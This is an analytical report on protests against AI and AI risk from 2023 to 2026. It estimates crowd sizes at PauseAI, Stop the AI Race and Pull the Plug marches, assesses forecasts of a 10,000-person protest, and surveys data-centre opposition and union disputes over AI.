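# Will large protests against AI risk emerge? The record of protests and of forecasts about them

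## What counts as a large protest against AI risk, and how is its size measured?

Small groups of activists have protested against the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, mostly outside the offices of the companies that build it. In 2026 some of their marches drew hundreds of people. Several writers have predicted much bigger crowds. The best-known prediction is in AI 2027, a story that gives dates for how the technology might develop, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In that story, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington DC in late 2026. Checking a prediction like this is difficult because it requires deciding which protests count and working out how many people came.

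### AI risk protests and anti-AI protests

People who talk about "AI risk" usually mean severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed human ability. Their main fear is that companies will build such systems without knowing how to control them, which could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Someone can hold this fear and still like the technology in most other respects. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time protester at a London march expects everyone to die if AI companies reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress" and calls worry about AI's water use dumb.

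Many people who march against AI have complaints other than the risk of extinction. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, a march invitation from the British campaign Pull The Plug, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, copyright theft and harm to marginalised groups, but does not mention extinction.

An *anti-AI protest* is any public gathering mainly against AI or its effects, including its effects on jobs, copyright, privacy and the places where companies want to build data centres. An *AI risk protest* is an anti-AI protest whose main demand concerns severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or extinction.

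Of two London marches against AI in late 2026, only the first counts as an AI risk protest, going by the marchers' demands. On 21 November, marchers demanded a pause in developing the most advanced systems because of the possible risks to humanity, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. On 5 December, marchers carried giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and 35 people came by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near their town, according to Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026).

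The distinction matters for scoring forecasts. AI 2027 predicted an anti-AI protest, so 10,000 people marching in Washington about unemployment would fulfil that forecast, but not a forecast that the public will protest over loss of control.

### The organisers

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a global pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely, with an international agency to oversee it. It lobbies politicians and holds legal, non-violent protests. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review of the British chapter's work, lists both its marches and an open letter signed by 63 UK politicians as main achievements.

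Stop AI, a group founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Its members use civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Stop the AI Race, the campaign behind a San Francisco march in March 2026, makes a narrower demand. It calls on every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab "credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan, who quotes the demand in *Stop AI march*, admired it as an objective that someone could conceivably meet. The campaign's tactics are also moderate. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to hesitant sympathisers, promised a police escort for the whole route.

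Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. The group organises marches and campaigns in universities, and it wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, panels of ordinary people whose decisions would be binding. Its marches are anti-AI protests in the sense above because they oppose what AI is doing and who controls it, although the group denies being "anti-AI" on its *About Us* page.

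QuitGPT is a consumer boycott that started in early 2026. It asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over OpenAI's political and military ties, so it belongs to the wider class.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under another name in 2000, and it now argues for an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence. It works mostly through research, books and draft treaties, and PauseAI UK defers to it on treaty texts. But MIRI has also offered to hold a march in Washington if 100,000 people pledge to come.

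### Three thresholds

This report uses three thresholds for protest size: 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people. A *large protest* is a gathering of at least 10,000 people in one place on one day, and a *mass protest* has at least 100,000.

The lowest threshold is a rough test of whether a protest draws people who don't know anyone else going. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, by one of that protest's organisers, reports that virtually everyone there had a personal connection to another attendee. A few hundred people can gather that way, but a crowd well past 1,000 probably can't, at least while the movement is small. The second threshold is the figure in AI 2027, and the third is the size of MIRI's pledge.

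"One place on one day" excludes totals added up across places or days. In May 2024, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries on a single day, but their combined number is weak evidence of whether any one city could draw a large crowd. The same caution applies to far bigger movements, such as the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump in March 2026, for which estimates of around eight million cover the whole United States.

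### How people count crowds

The size of a march is nearly always an estimate, because there are no ticket sales to count, and it often comes from someone with a stake in the answer, such as an organiser who wants a high number. Police and other officials have less reason to exaggerate, but their estimates can differ widely. After the 1993 march in Washington for lesbian, gay and bisexual rights, the organisers claimed a million people, the city's police said between 800,000 and more than a million, and the National Park Service said 300,000. Two years later Louis Farrakhan, who organised the Million Man March, threatened to sue over an official count of 400,000, and the Park Service stopped publishing estimates for rallies on the National Mall. If 10,000 people gathered there to protest against AI, the figure would have to come from the organisers, the press or researchers.

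Reporters estimate a crowd's size by eye or repeat what an organiser or a police officer told them. Three articles that give the same number may therefore all rely on one estimate.

The standard way to get a better estimate is to multiply the crowd's density by its area. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism lecturer in Berkeley, devised the method, which divides the space the crowd occupies into sections and multiplies the number of people in a typical section by the number of sections. If a rally fills 250 metres of a street 20 metres wide, it covers 5,000 square metres. At two people per square metre, which is fairly tight, the crowd is 10,000. At one per square metre it is 5,000, which is too few to count as a large protest. The area can be measured on a map, so most of the error comes from the density, which also varies between the front of a crowd and its edges. The method also gives an upper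 limit. Five people per square metre is already cramped, so a claim of 40,000 for that stretch of street, or eight per square metre, would be hard to believe.

A march is harder to count than a stationary crowd because it moves. An observer can stand at a fixed point, count how many people pass in a minute, and multiply by the number of minutes the march takes to pass. For a photograph taken from above, an analyst can lay a grid of evenly spaced small squares over the picture at a random position, count the heads inside the squares, and divide by the share of the picture the squares cover. If there are only a few hundred people, someone can count them all.

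Researchers who compare many protests rely on event datasets. Jeremy Pressman of the University of Connecticut and Erica Chenoweth of Harvard direct the best-known American one, the Crowd Counting Consortium. Its staff gather reports of protests in the United States and record the low and high crowd estimates for each where they find them. The dataset is useful for seeing which protests happened and how they compare. However, the staff mostly collect other people's estimates, so they can't correct inaccurate ones, and they can miss small protests that nobody reported.

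Sign-ups are a poor substitute for these measures and can mislead in either direction. PauseAI's registration page for its London march of 28 February 2026 showed "24 Going", but more than ten times that number marched. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that in September 2026 tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. But two months later, the march for a pause that CiudadCCS covered drew about 1,000 people.

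### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the February march with several smaller groups. They called it the March Against the Machines, a name Pull the Plug used again in December. It started at OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, went through King's Cross past the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, and finished in a church hall, where people ate and then discussed AI in small groups. Published turnout figures range from 100 to "thousands".

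The lowest estimate comes from a hostile columnist, Evans (2026), who put "a group of 100 activists" at the opening rally in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. That could be accurate for the rally but too low for the march, since people often arrive late. Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report, describes "around a couple of hundred people" going from office to office. A critical participant, sayyesdono, wrote of "a few hundred" in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*.

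Four of the estimates are close to 300. PauseAI (2026) announced on the day that "more than 300" had marched, and *One year of PauseAI UK* later gave "around 300". Transformer's news report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, gives an estimated 300 at the peak. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, by a first-time protester, also gives a guess of about 300, with an 80% confidence interval of 200 to 500, the only margin of error attached to any of the estimates.

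The figure of 500 comes from Pull the Plug, and Transformer made clear that it covers the entire day, including the indoor assembly. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), a later post on a minor website, omits this qualification and states that "up to 500 protesters marched".

Even as a total for the day, 500 looks high. The protester's account describes about a dozen tables at the assembly, with six people at the writer's own. If the other tables were similar, roughly 70 people attended, which fits Real Media's report of "dozens". Many of them had presumably marched, so to get from 300 at the peak to 500 in total, well over a hundred other people must have joined for part of the route and missed the peak. That is possible on a Saturday in central London, but the accounts of the day contain no sign of it.

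The figure of "thousands" comes from Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which a volunteer for the group's media team recalled marching with "thousands of other people". The volunteer gave no basis for the number and was walking near the front, where it is hard to judge the size of a crowd. Two thousand marchers at one per square metre would fill a seven-metre-wide carriageway for nearly 300 metres. No other witness described a crowd close to that size.

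The most credible estimate is about 300 people at the peak. The strongest reason is that PauseAI gave no higher figure, though it had a strong incentive to because it was keen to call this the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The agreement between sources is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Transformer's reporter did not say who made the estimate and the first-time protester is a friend of PauseAI UK's deputy director. But the critics and the sympathetic outsiders gave similar figures, and 200 to 500 is a sensible range. That whole range is below 1,000, so the dispute does not affect which thresholds the protest meets. For a crowd of around 10,000, the same proportional spread would run from under 7,000 to almost 17,000, and whether a forecast came true could depend on which estimate was used.

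It is less clear whether these 300 people held an AI risk protest than how many of them there were. PauseAI demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, citing the risks of loss of control and extinction. Pull the Plug came to talk about present harms, and the speeches covered app-store prices and nuclear power as well as the end of humanity. The first-time protester thought the overall mood was "generic lefty anti-big-tech".

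The participants also disagree about the mix. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups were there in equal numbers. The protester estimated that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's, while a commenter on that account guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. The march was an AI risk protest judging by the demand it took to the companies, but the number of people who came mainly for that reason may have been 150 or 75.

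## How large have protests against AI risk been so far?

The largest known AI risk protest, a march in London on 21 November 2026, drew between several hundred and about 1,000 people. No other has clearly passed 400, and many have drawn only a few dozen. Even the highest estimate for the London march is a tenth of the threshold for a large protest.

### 2023 to 2025

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. Joseph Miller, who now directs the group, told Foot that he attended and that a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, organised it.

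Protests over the next two years drew a few dozen people. In February 2024, dozens gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco to oppose artificial general intelligence and the company's work with the military. In London, PauseAI UK's largest protest before the summer of 2025 had fewer than 50 people.

In June 2025 PauseAI held a conference in London for around 60 volunteers from several countries. Around the same time, dozens of people protested outside Google DeepMind, accusing Google of breaking its promises on safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. PauseAI's organisers scheduled the events together because they find it easier to sign people up for a conference than for a protest, and they invite the same people to both. This makes the crowd bigger, but some of the protesters are committed volunteers who have travelled a long way, so the turnout is a poor measure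 of support in the host city.

In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, and Denys Sheremet fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Six months later he helped to organise the first Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, where protesters made nearly the same demand of every major lab.

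*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in the same month. It argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. PauseAI supporters held events in several cities to coincide with the book's release. The registration page for the New York event, *'If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies' AI Safety Vigil*, lists 24 people as having attended.

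### The marches of 2026

The London march of 28 February 2026, with about 300 people at its peak, was several times larger than any earlier protest against AI risk. A march in San Francisco followed on 21 March, going from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, put the crowd at nearly 200. One of the speakers gave a lower figure in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, counting about 50 people who went on to a park afterwards, plus "another hundred or so others". The two estimates are close, so 150 to 200 is a safe range.

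Turnout at the second San Francisco march, on 11 July, is much less certain. One report put it at about 400, and another gave a range of 100 to 350. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, described "a big crowd, numbering in the low hundreds". A turnout of 400 would mean that attendance in San Francisco had doubled in under four months and overtaken that of London's February march, while 100 would mean it had fallen. Sloan was there and was pleasantly surprised by the turnout, so a figure near 100 is unlikely, but "low hundreds" would be an odd way to describe 400 people. The true figure was probably between 200 and 350.

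News coverage of AI risk surged in September 2026, after AI agents hacked into companies' systems and a resignation drew attention to researchers' fears of extinction. PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, while sign-ups were pouring in. Two days later, Stop the AI Race held a rally in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the local television station KTVU.

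A new group called Irreplaceable then organised a national walkout for 20 October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Two dozen people at each of 50 sites would make about 1,200. That is a respectable number for a group only two months old, but the crowd at each site would have been small.

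PauseAI UK's march in London on 21 November was the group's largest so far. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put it at around 1,000 people, as did CiudadCCS. Neither outlet gave a source for the number, and both may have taken it from the organisers. A reporter for Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, interviewed several marchers and wrote only of "hundreds" in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an article for its Albanian service. These accounts may be consistent, since a crowd of 800 could be described either way. PauseAI's description of the march as a record implies that it beat February's 300. The march therefore came close to the lowest of the three thresholds, 1,000 people, and may have reached it.

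On 5 December Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Both Mills and Murden, who covered it for Socialist Worker, reported that hundreds of people took part. Socialist Worker supports marches of this kind, so it had little reason to understate the number.

The table gives the lowest and highest credible counts. It leaves out protests without a published head count, including two in Washington.

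| Date | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | Pause frontier AI | 2 | 2 | Foot |
| Feb 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI and others | Stop work on general AI and for the military | Dozens | Dozens | Press reports |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | Keep safety-testing promises | Dozens | Dozens | Press reports |
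| Sept 2025 | San Francisco and London | Hunger strikers | Stop the race to build more powerful AI | 1 | 2 | Press reports |
| 28 Feb 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | Company heads to back a pause | 200 | 500 | PauseAI, Transformer |
| 21 Mar 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Each lab to pause if the others do | 150 | 200 | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Dada |
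| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Same | 100 | 400 | Sloan, other reports |
| 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce | Stop the AI Race | Same | About 24 | About 24 | Torrez |
| 20 Oct 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Irreplaceable | Freeze AI until Congress sets rules | About 24 | About 24 | KQED |
| 21 Nov 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Pause advanced AI | Hundreds | 1,000 | Anadolu Agency, Mills, CiudadCCS |
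| 5 Dec 2026 | London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Regulate AI, limit data centres | Hundreds | Hundreds | Murden, Mills |

London's protests have clearly grown. Even if only 500 people marched on 21 November, that is more than ten times the size of any protest PauseAI UK had held by early 2025. (Whether such growth can continue is a separate question, which depends on more than these few data points.)

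Protests in San Francisco drew a few hundred people in July, two dozen in September and two dozen again in October. The July march was on a Saturday, while the September rally was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout was on a Tuesday. All five protests in the table that drew at least 100 people took place on Saturdays, and none of those known to have been on a weekday drew more than dozens. A rally outside a conference also takes less organizing than a march with a route, a police escort and weeks of promotion. The two autumn protests are therefore weak evidence about whether support in San Francisco fell, and only another Saturday march there would be a fair comparison with July. The autumn turnout does show that the news of September 2026 didn't by itself bring crowds out on a working day.

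### Washington DC

Whether AI 2027's forecast comes true depends on the turnout in Washington. Several small protests about AI have taken place there, but the evidence on their size is poor.

The earliest of these protests for which any figure exists had hardly any participants. Sometime before 2026, PauseAI DC marched from the Capitol to the State Department to demand that American diplomats start negotiating an international treaty on AI. Its registration page, *DC March for an AI Treaty*, shows "7 Went". Registration pages can fall far short of the real number, as London's did in February 2026, but a march even ten times as large would have had only 70 people.

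PauseAI US, which operates independently of the other chapters, held a more ambitious protest on the lawn in front of the Capitol from 4 to 6 pm on Monday 13 April 2026. Its purpose was to demand regulation of "unsafe, superintelligent AI", in the words of the invitation. The protest followed a weekend of training in lobbying, and many of the protesters had meetings with congressional staff that day or the next. Some had come from as far away as Idaho and Alaska. The organisers had promised "our largest demonstration ever" in *PauseCon US*, an advance notice inviting people to apply for the training.

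Nobody seems to have published a head count for the PauseCon 2026 protest in Washington. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by a MIRI employee who went in a personal capacity, describes "a large and visible group of people", but the writer had never been to a protest before and had no other to compare it with. PauseAI US had arranged congressional meetings for at least 60 people, according to the same account. Most of them presumably joined the protest, so 60 is a reasonable lower bound. The crowd was probably no more than 300, because a larger one would have broken the record set in London six weeks before, and PauseAI US would surely have announced that. The writer noticed little interest from passers-by and suspected that people in Washington see so many protests that they have stopped paying attention. Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article in the business magazine Fortune, includes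 a photograph of Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, at "a recent demonstration on Capitol Hill". The photograph probably shows this event, but the article is about the questions both groups faced after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

In August 2026, police arrested student activists who had blocked the entrance to an office used by AI lobbyists, according to *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026), a post on a conservative blog hostile to the activists. This was a sit-in, a tactic that doesn't require large numbers of people. One participant said they were protesting because "the scales slide between the people and the billionaires". That complaint is about inequality, and it fits anti-AI protests in general better than protests against AI risk.

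Activists also called for marches in six cities, including Washington, on 14 November 2026. There seems to be no reliable count for any of them. Several thousand people marching against AI in Washington less than two weeks after the midterm elections would have made national news, so the lack of such coverage is fairly strong evidence that far fewer marched there.

MIRI's march depends on 100,000 pledges and still has no date. MIRI set the condition because marches "can send the wrong message if they're small", according to the pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 had asked to hear about progress. In August MIRI was still collecting pledges on the same condition. It aims to give at least a month's notice, so barring an emergency, even a sudden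 rush of pledges in December 2026 would lead to a march in 2027.

### Other countries

No AI risk protest outside Britain and the United States appears to have drawn several thousand people. PauseAI has chapters in France, Germany and elsewhere, and its supporters have protested in many cities since 2023, but in small numbers. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) mocked a protest in Poland in September 2026 and two on the American west coast. PauseAI's February 2026 gathering in Brussels was a training weekend with a conference in the European Parliament.

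English-language searches could easily miss a protest in a country whose press few foreigners read. But PauseAI's organisers track and announce record turnouts, which is a reason to doubt that the searches have missed a very big one. They described the London march of 21 November as their largest to date, so none of their chapters abroad can have held a larger one by then. An unrelated group could still have held a big protest, perhaps one led by a trade union and mainly about jobs. But if a crowd of thousands had demanded a halt to superintelligence, PauseAI's members would almost certainly have spread the news, because it would have been so useful to their campaign.

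### Who came

*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* suggests that the first San Francisco march mostly attracted people who already believed that AI would probably go out of control and kill everyone. It adds that most of them had not attended PauseAI's earlier protests. Timing and branding may explain why they came to this one. Dada reported that academics and former employees of AI companies took part, along with members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, came straight from his son's birthday party to speak at the march, and talked about the possibility that the boy would never grow up.

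By July the San Francisco crowd also included people with less extreme fears. Sloan joined out of concern that AI companies are releasing a technology nobody understands faster than society can adapt to it, and thought a pause would be worthwhile "even if the danger isn't as existential" as the most worried people imagine. Sloan enjoyed the march, which had a marching band, someone dressed as a robot and a "goofy and polite" mood. On the way from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, the marchers passed a baseball stadium during a game, and Sloan guessed that most of the fans inside agreed with them more than with the AI companies. *Reflections* describes a similar thought in the park after the March protest, where hundreds of people unconnected with it were enjoying the sun.

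In London in November, the three marchers who spoke to Anadolu Agency all talked about extinction or loss of control. Chris (33) admitted that this "sounds very crazy" and like science fiction, but wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. Alastair (60) called the competition between companies a mad race that nobody would win. Josh (24) feared an AI smarter than all humans. Three people may not represent the crowd, and a reporter covering a march for a pause would naturally look for marchers with that concern. Still, their answers differ greatly from the mixed complaints at the February march, where as few as 75 people may have come mainly because of severe risks. If most of the November crowd shared these three marchers' views, the number of Londoners willing to march about AI risk in particular grew even faster than turnout.

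Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before they joined. The group sees this as an advantage, because newcomers interest journalists and may appeal to people who dislike politics. But it also means that few members bring networks of fellow activists like those a trade union or climate group can call on.

### Shared marches and separate ones

People who fear extinction and people who object to AI's present effects have often protested together, though not always under the same banner. PauseAI UK deliberately works with concerns that are easier to grasp than extinction, such as job losses and autonomous weapons. It treats these as serious problems in their own right and as a way to get people worried about superhuman AI. The same idea was popular at PauseAI US's training weekend in Washington. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one volunteer who ran a petition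 stall said passers-by would ask whether it was for or against AI, then rush to sign when they heard it was against. Another speaker talked of an "avalanche of outrage" that nobody can fully control but campaigners can try to aim.

Irreplaceable's October walkout was the broadest attempt to do this. The group's founders include climate activists, trade unions and leaders of civil rights organisations. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement, as well as Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which focus mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. All of them could support a "freeze", though for different reasons. Outside OpenAI's office, an organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke to people holding signs that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". KQED counted two dozen people at the site.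 No fewer were counted at Dreamforce a month earlier, when Stop the AI Race had protested under its own name. The partners publicly backed the walkout, but very few of their members seem to have come to that site. People also had to leave work or class to join, which is harder than giving up a Saturday afternoon.

People have also protested against AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reports that about 50 people rallied against AI in schools at Google's New York office on 11 November. They were angry that Google planned to disable its search engine for schools that switched off its AI features. Comics artists, librarians and parents' groups took part, as did New York Communities for Change, a partner in the October walkout. *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a feature in *Huck* magazine on British and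 other grassroots groups, describes a similar range of people, including scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren.

Combining these causes can also put people off. Sloan would not have joined a march about "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'", and the first-time protester in London had mixed feelings about the February march. People who mainly want companies to stop building more powerful models can feel out of place in a crowd that opposes all AI.

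By the end of 2026 the two camps in London were marching separately. Pull The Plug's sign-up form for 5 December invited supporters to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. Some placards in December still read "Stop AI before it stops us", so the division wasn't complete. In February the two groups had needed each other to gather 300 people, but nine months later each could bring out hundreds without the other as co-organiser. A joint march might have comfortably passed 1,000 people if hardly anyone went to both, but it would have been little larger than PauseAI UK's in November if most of the December marchers had also been at that one.

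## What other forms has public opposition to AI taken?

Far more people have opposed AI by voting, striking or signing something than by marching. Most wanted to protect their neighbourhood or job, and relatively few were demanding protection from AI that nobody can control.

### How residents block data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the biggest new ones exist mainly to train and run AI models. In the United States, a developer usually needs a local government's permission to build one. If the zoning rules don't already allow it, the developer asks the town or county to change them, and officials hold a public hearing before they vote. Opponents try to fill these hearings. At one in New Jersey that PBS News filmed, a woman told officials to end the project, resign or face legal action, and the crowd cheered.

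Officials can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on data centres that gives them time to write rules on noise, water use and distance from houses. Some do this before any developer has applied. Harpersville, Alabama, for example, paused data centres for six months because developers had approached neighbouring towns (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium until 2031 to protect its water supply. New York passed a statewide moratorium, which Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, took as a sign of how fast the movement was growing in both Democratic and Republican areas.

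Opponents who lose a vote can go to court. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports that in 2025 some of them challenged "by-right" development, in which a project that fits the existing zoning needs no special approval.

In some places residents can also put the matter to a referendum. Port Washington, a suburb of Milwaukee, held the first US referendum against data centres in April 2026, and voters approved the restrictions by about two to one (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%. At least one project there was nearly ready to build (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

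### How many projects they have stopped

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts the data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its own reports cover 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a count by another data provider, Relae, that includes only cancellations.

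| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Dozens | $152–156 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| Apr–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| July–Sept 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled | McLaren |

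The drop from 45 projects to 16 is probably not meaningful, because cancellations are much rarer than delays. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025, so by its measure opposition was still growing. Local governments refused seven of the 16 projects and ruled out four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The fall from 75 to 45 compares the same kind of count, but a single quarter's count depends a lot on when councils vote.

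The dollar figures also need some caution, because they are the sums developers planned to invest, often over many years, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Local opposition has made the data-centre boom slower and more expensive in some places but has not ended it. The largest American technology companies had allocated $725 billion to capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centres.

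The number of organised groups has grown even faster than the number of stalled projects. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* counted 188 groups across the country. Fortune (2026) reported 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. Better tracking may explain some of the increase, but a fourfold rise in nine months is too large for that to be the main explanation.

### The largest data-centre crowds

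The largest crowd to oppose a data centre may be the one that came to a county commission meeting in rural Box Elder County, Utah, on 4 May 2026. The commissioners were voting on the Stratos Project, a 40,000-acre development planned near the Great Salt Lake and backed by the television personality Kevin O'Leary. *A massive AI data center transforms rural Utah into a national flashpoint* (Martinez, 2026) puts the crowd at over a thousand, though the figure could be too high because Martinez was writing for an activist outlet.

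Estimates for two later rallies at the state capitol are lower. FOX 13 quoted the Utah Highway Patrol's figure of about 400 people at the peak on 14 May, and KSL NewsRadio's *‘This is our water’* (2026) reported more than 600 on 23 May.

The crowd of a thousand in Box Elder County was roughly as large as the biggest AI risk protest, the London march of November 2026, but the county has only about 60,000 residents. If most of the crowd lived there, more than one resident in a hundred turned out on a Monday. The same share of London's population would be about 150,000 people.

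Opponents have also protested in many places at once. Humans First, a right-wing non-profit, called a National Day of Action for 18 July 2026 against 120 construction projects in 37 states. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes dozens of people standing in heavy rain outside the borough hall in Kenilworth, New Jersey. If the 120 sites drew an average of 50 people each, which is a guess, the national total would have been 6,000.

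### Water, noise and AI itself

These gatherings count as anti-AI protests, but most of the complaints are about noise and the use of water and electricity, and would apply to any industrial plant with the same effects. Protesters at Kenilworth chanted "We want water, not AI!"

Some opponents object to the technology itself. One woman at the Utah rally of 14 May told FOX 13 that AI "is basically destroying everything", then said that people needed water instead. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that people in focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When Buchanan's team explained that data centres help to run services like Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres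 should be built.

It is hard to tell how much of the opposition comes from feelings like these. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. This suggests that many of them have broader motives, although few Americans of any opinion live near a data centre, and people can reasonably worry that one will be built near them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a poll in which people cared most about what a data centre would do to life in their community.

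The best evidence that attitudes to AI and to data centres are separate comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found that people who use AI are less negative about it than non-users but no less negative about data centres. If people opposed data centres mainly because they opposed AI, AI users should mind data centres less. So most of this movement would probably survive even if AI companies made their models perfectly safe. Much of it would probably fade if the companies built their data centres in the desert and paid for their own power.

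### Strikes

The biggest labour disputes to involve AI took place in Hollywood in 2023. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days from 2 May. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has around 160,000 members, joined them in July and struck for 118 days.

Both unions won clauses on AI. The writers' agreement bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or as source material, which could have reduced writers' credits and pay. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. Under the actors' agreement, studios must get an actor's consent, and pay the actor, to use a digital replica of them. Studios that want to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

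Thousands of people marched in Los Angeles during these strikes, more than have joined any AI risk protest. The marches don't count as anti-AI protests, though, because the strikers' main demands were about pay, especially from streaming. The membership figures also don't measure crowd size, because members can strike without joining a picket or rally.

SAG-AFTRA's strike against video game companies, which ran from July 2024 to the summer of 2025, fits the definition better. When it began, the companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals, all but the one on AI. The eventual deal requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers withdraw consent to new material during a strike. Pickets in that dispute were anti-AI protests about jobs. But the contract covered only about 2,500 performers, so even a picket that all of them attended would have fallen far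 short of 10,000 people.

Unions may matter more to future protests than these numbers suggest. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes over AI and found that individuals usually react to a harm they have already suffered, while unions and professional groups often act before their members are harmed. People who fear a catastrophe from future AI need organisations that can act in advance. At the Newsweek event that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, described younger union members in Michigan who were already scared for careers they had just begun.

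### Petitions and boycotts

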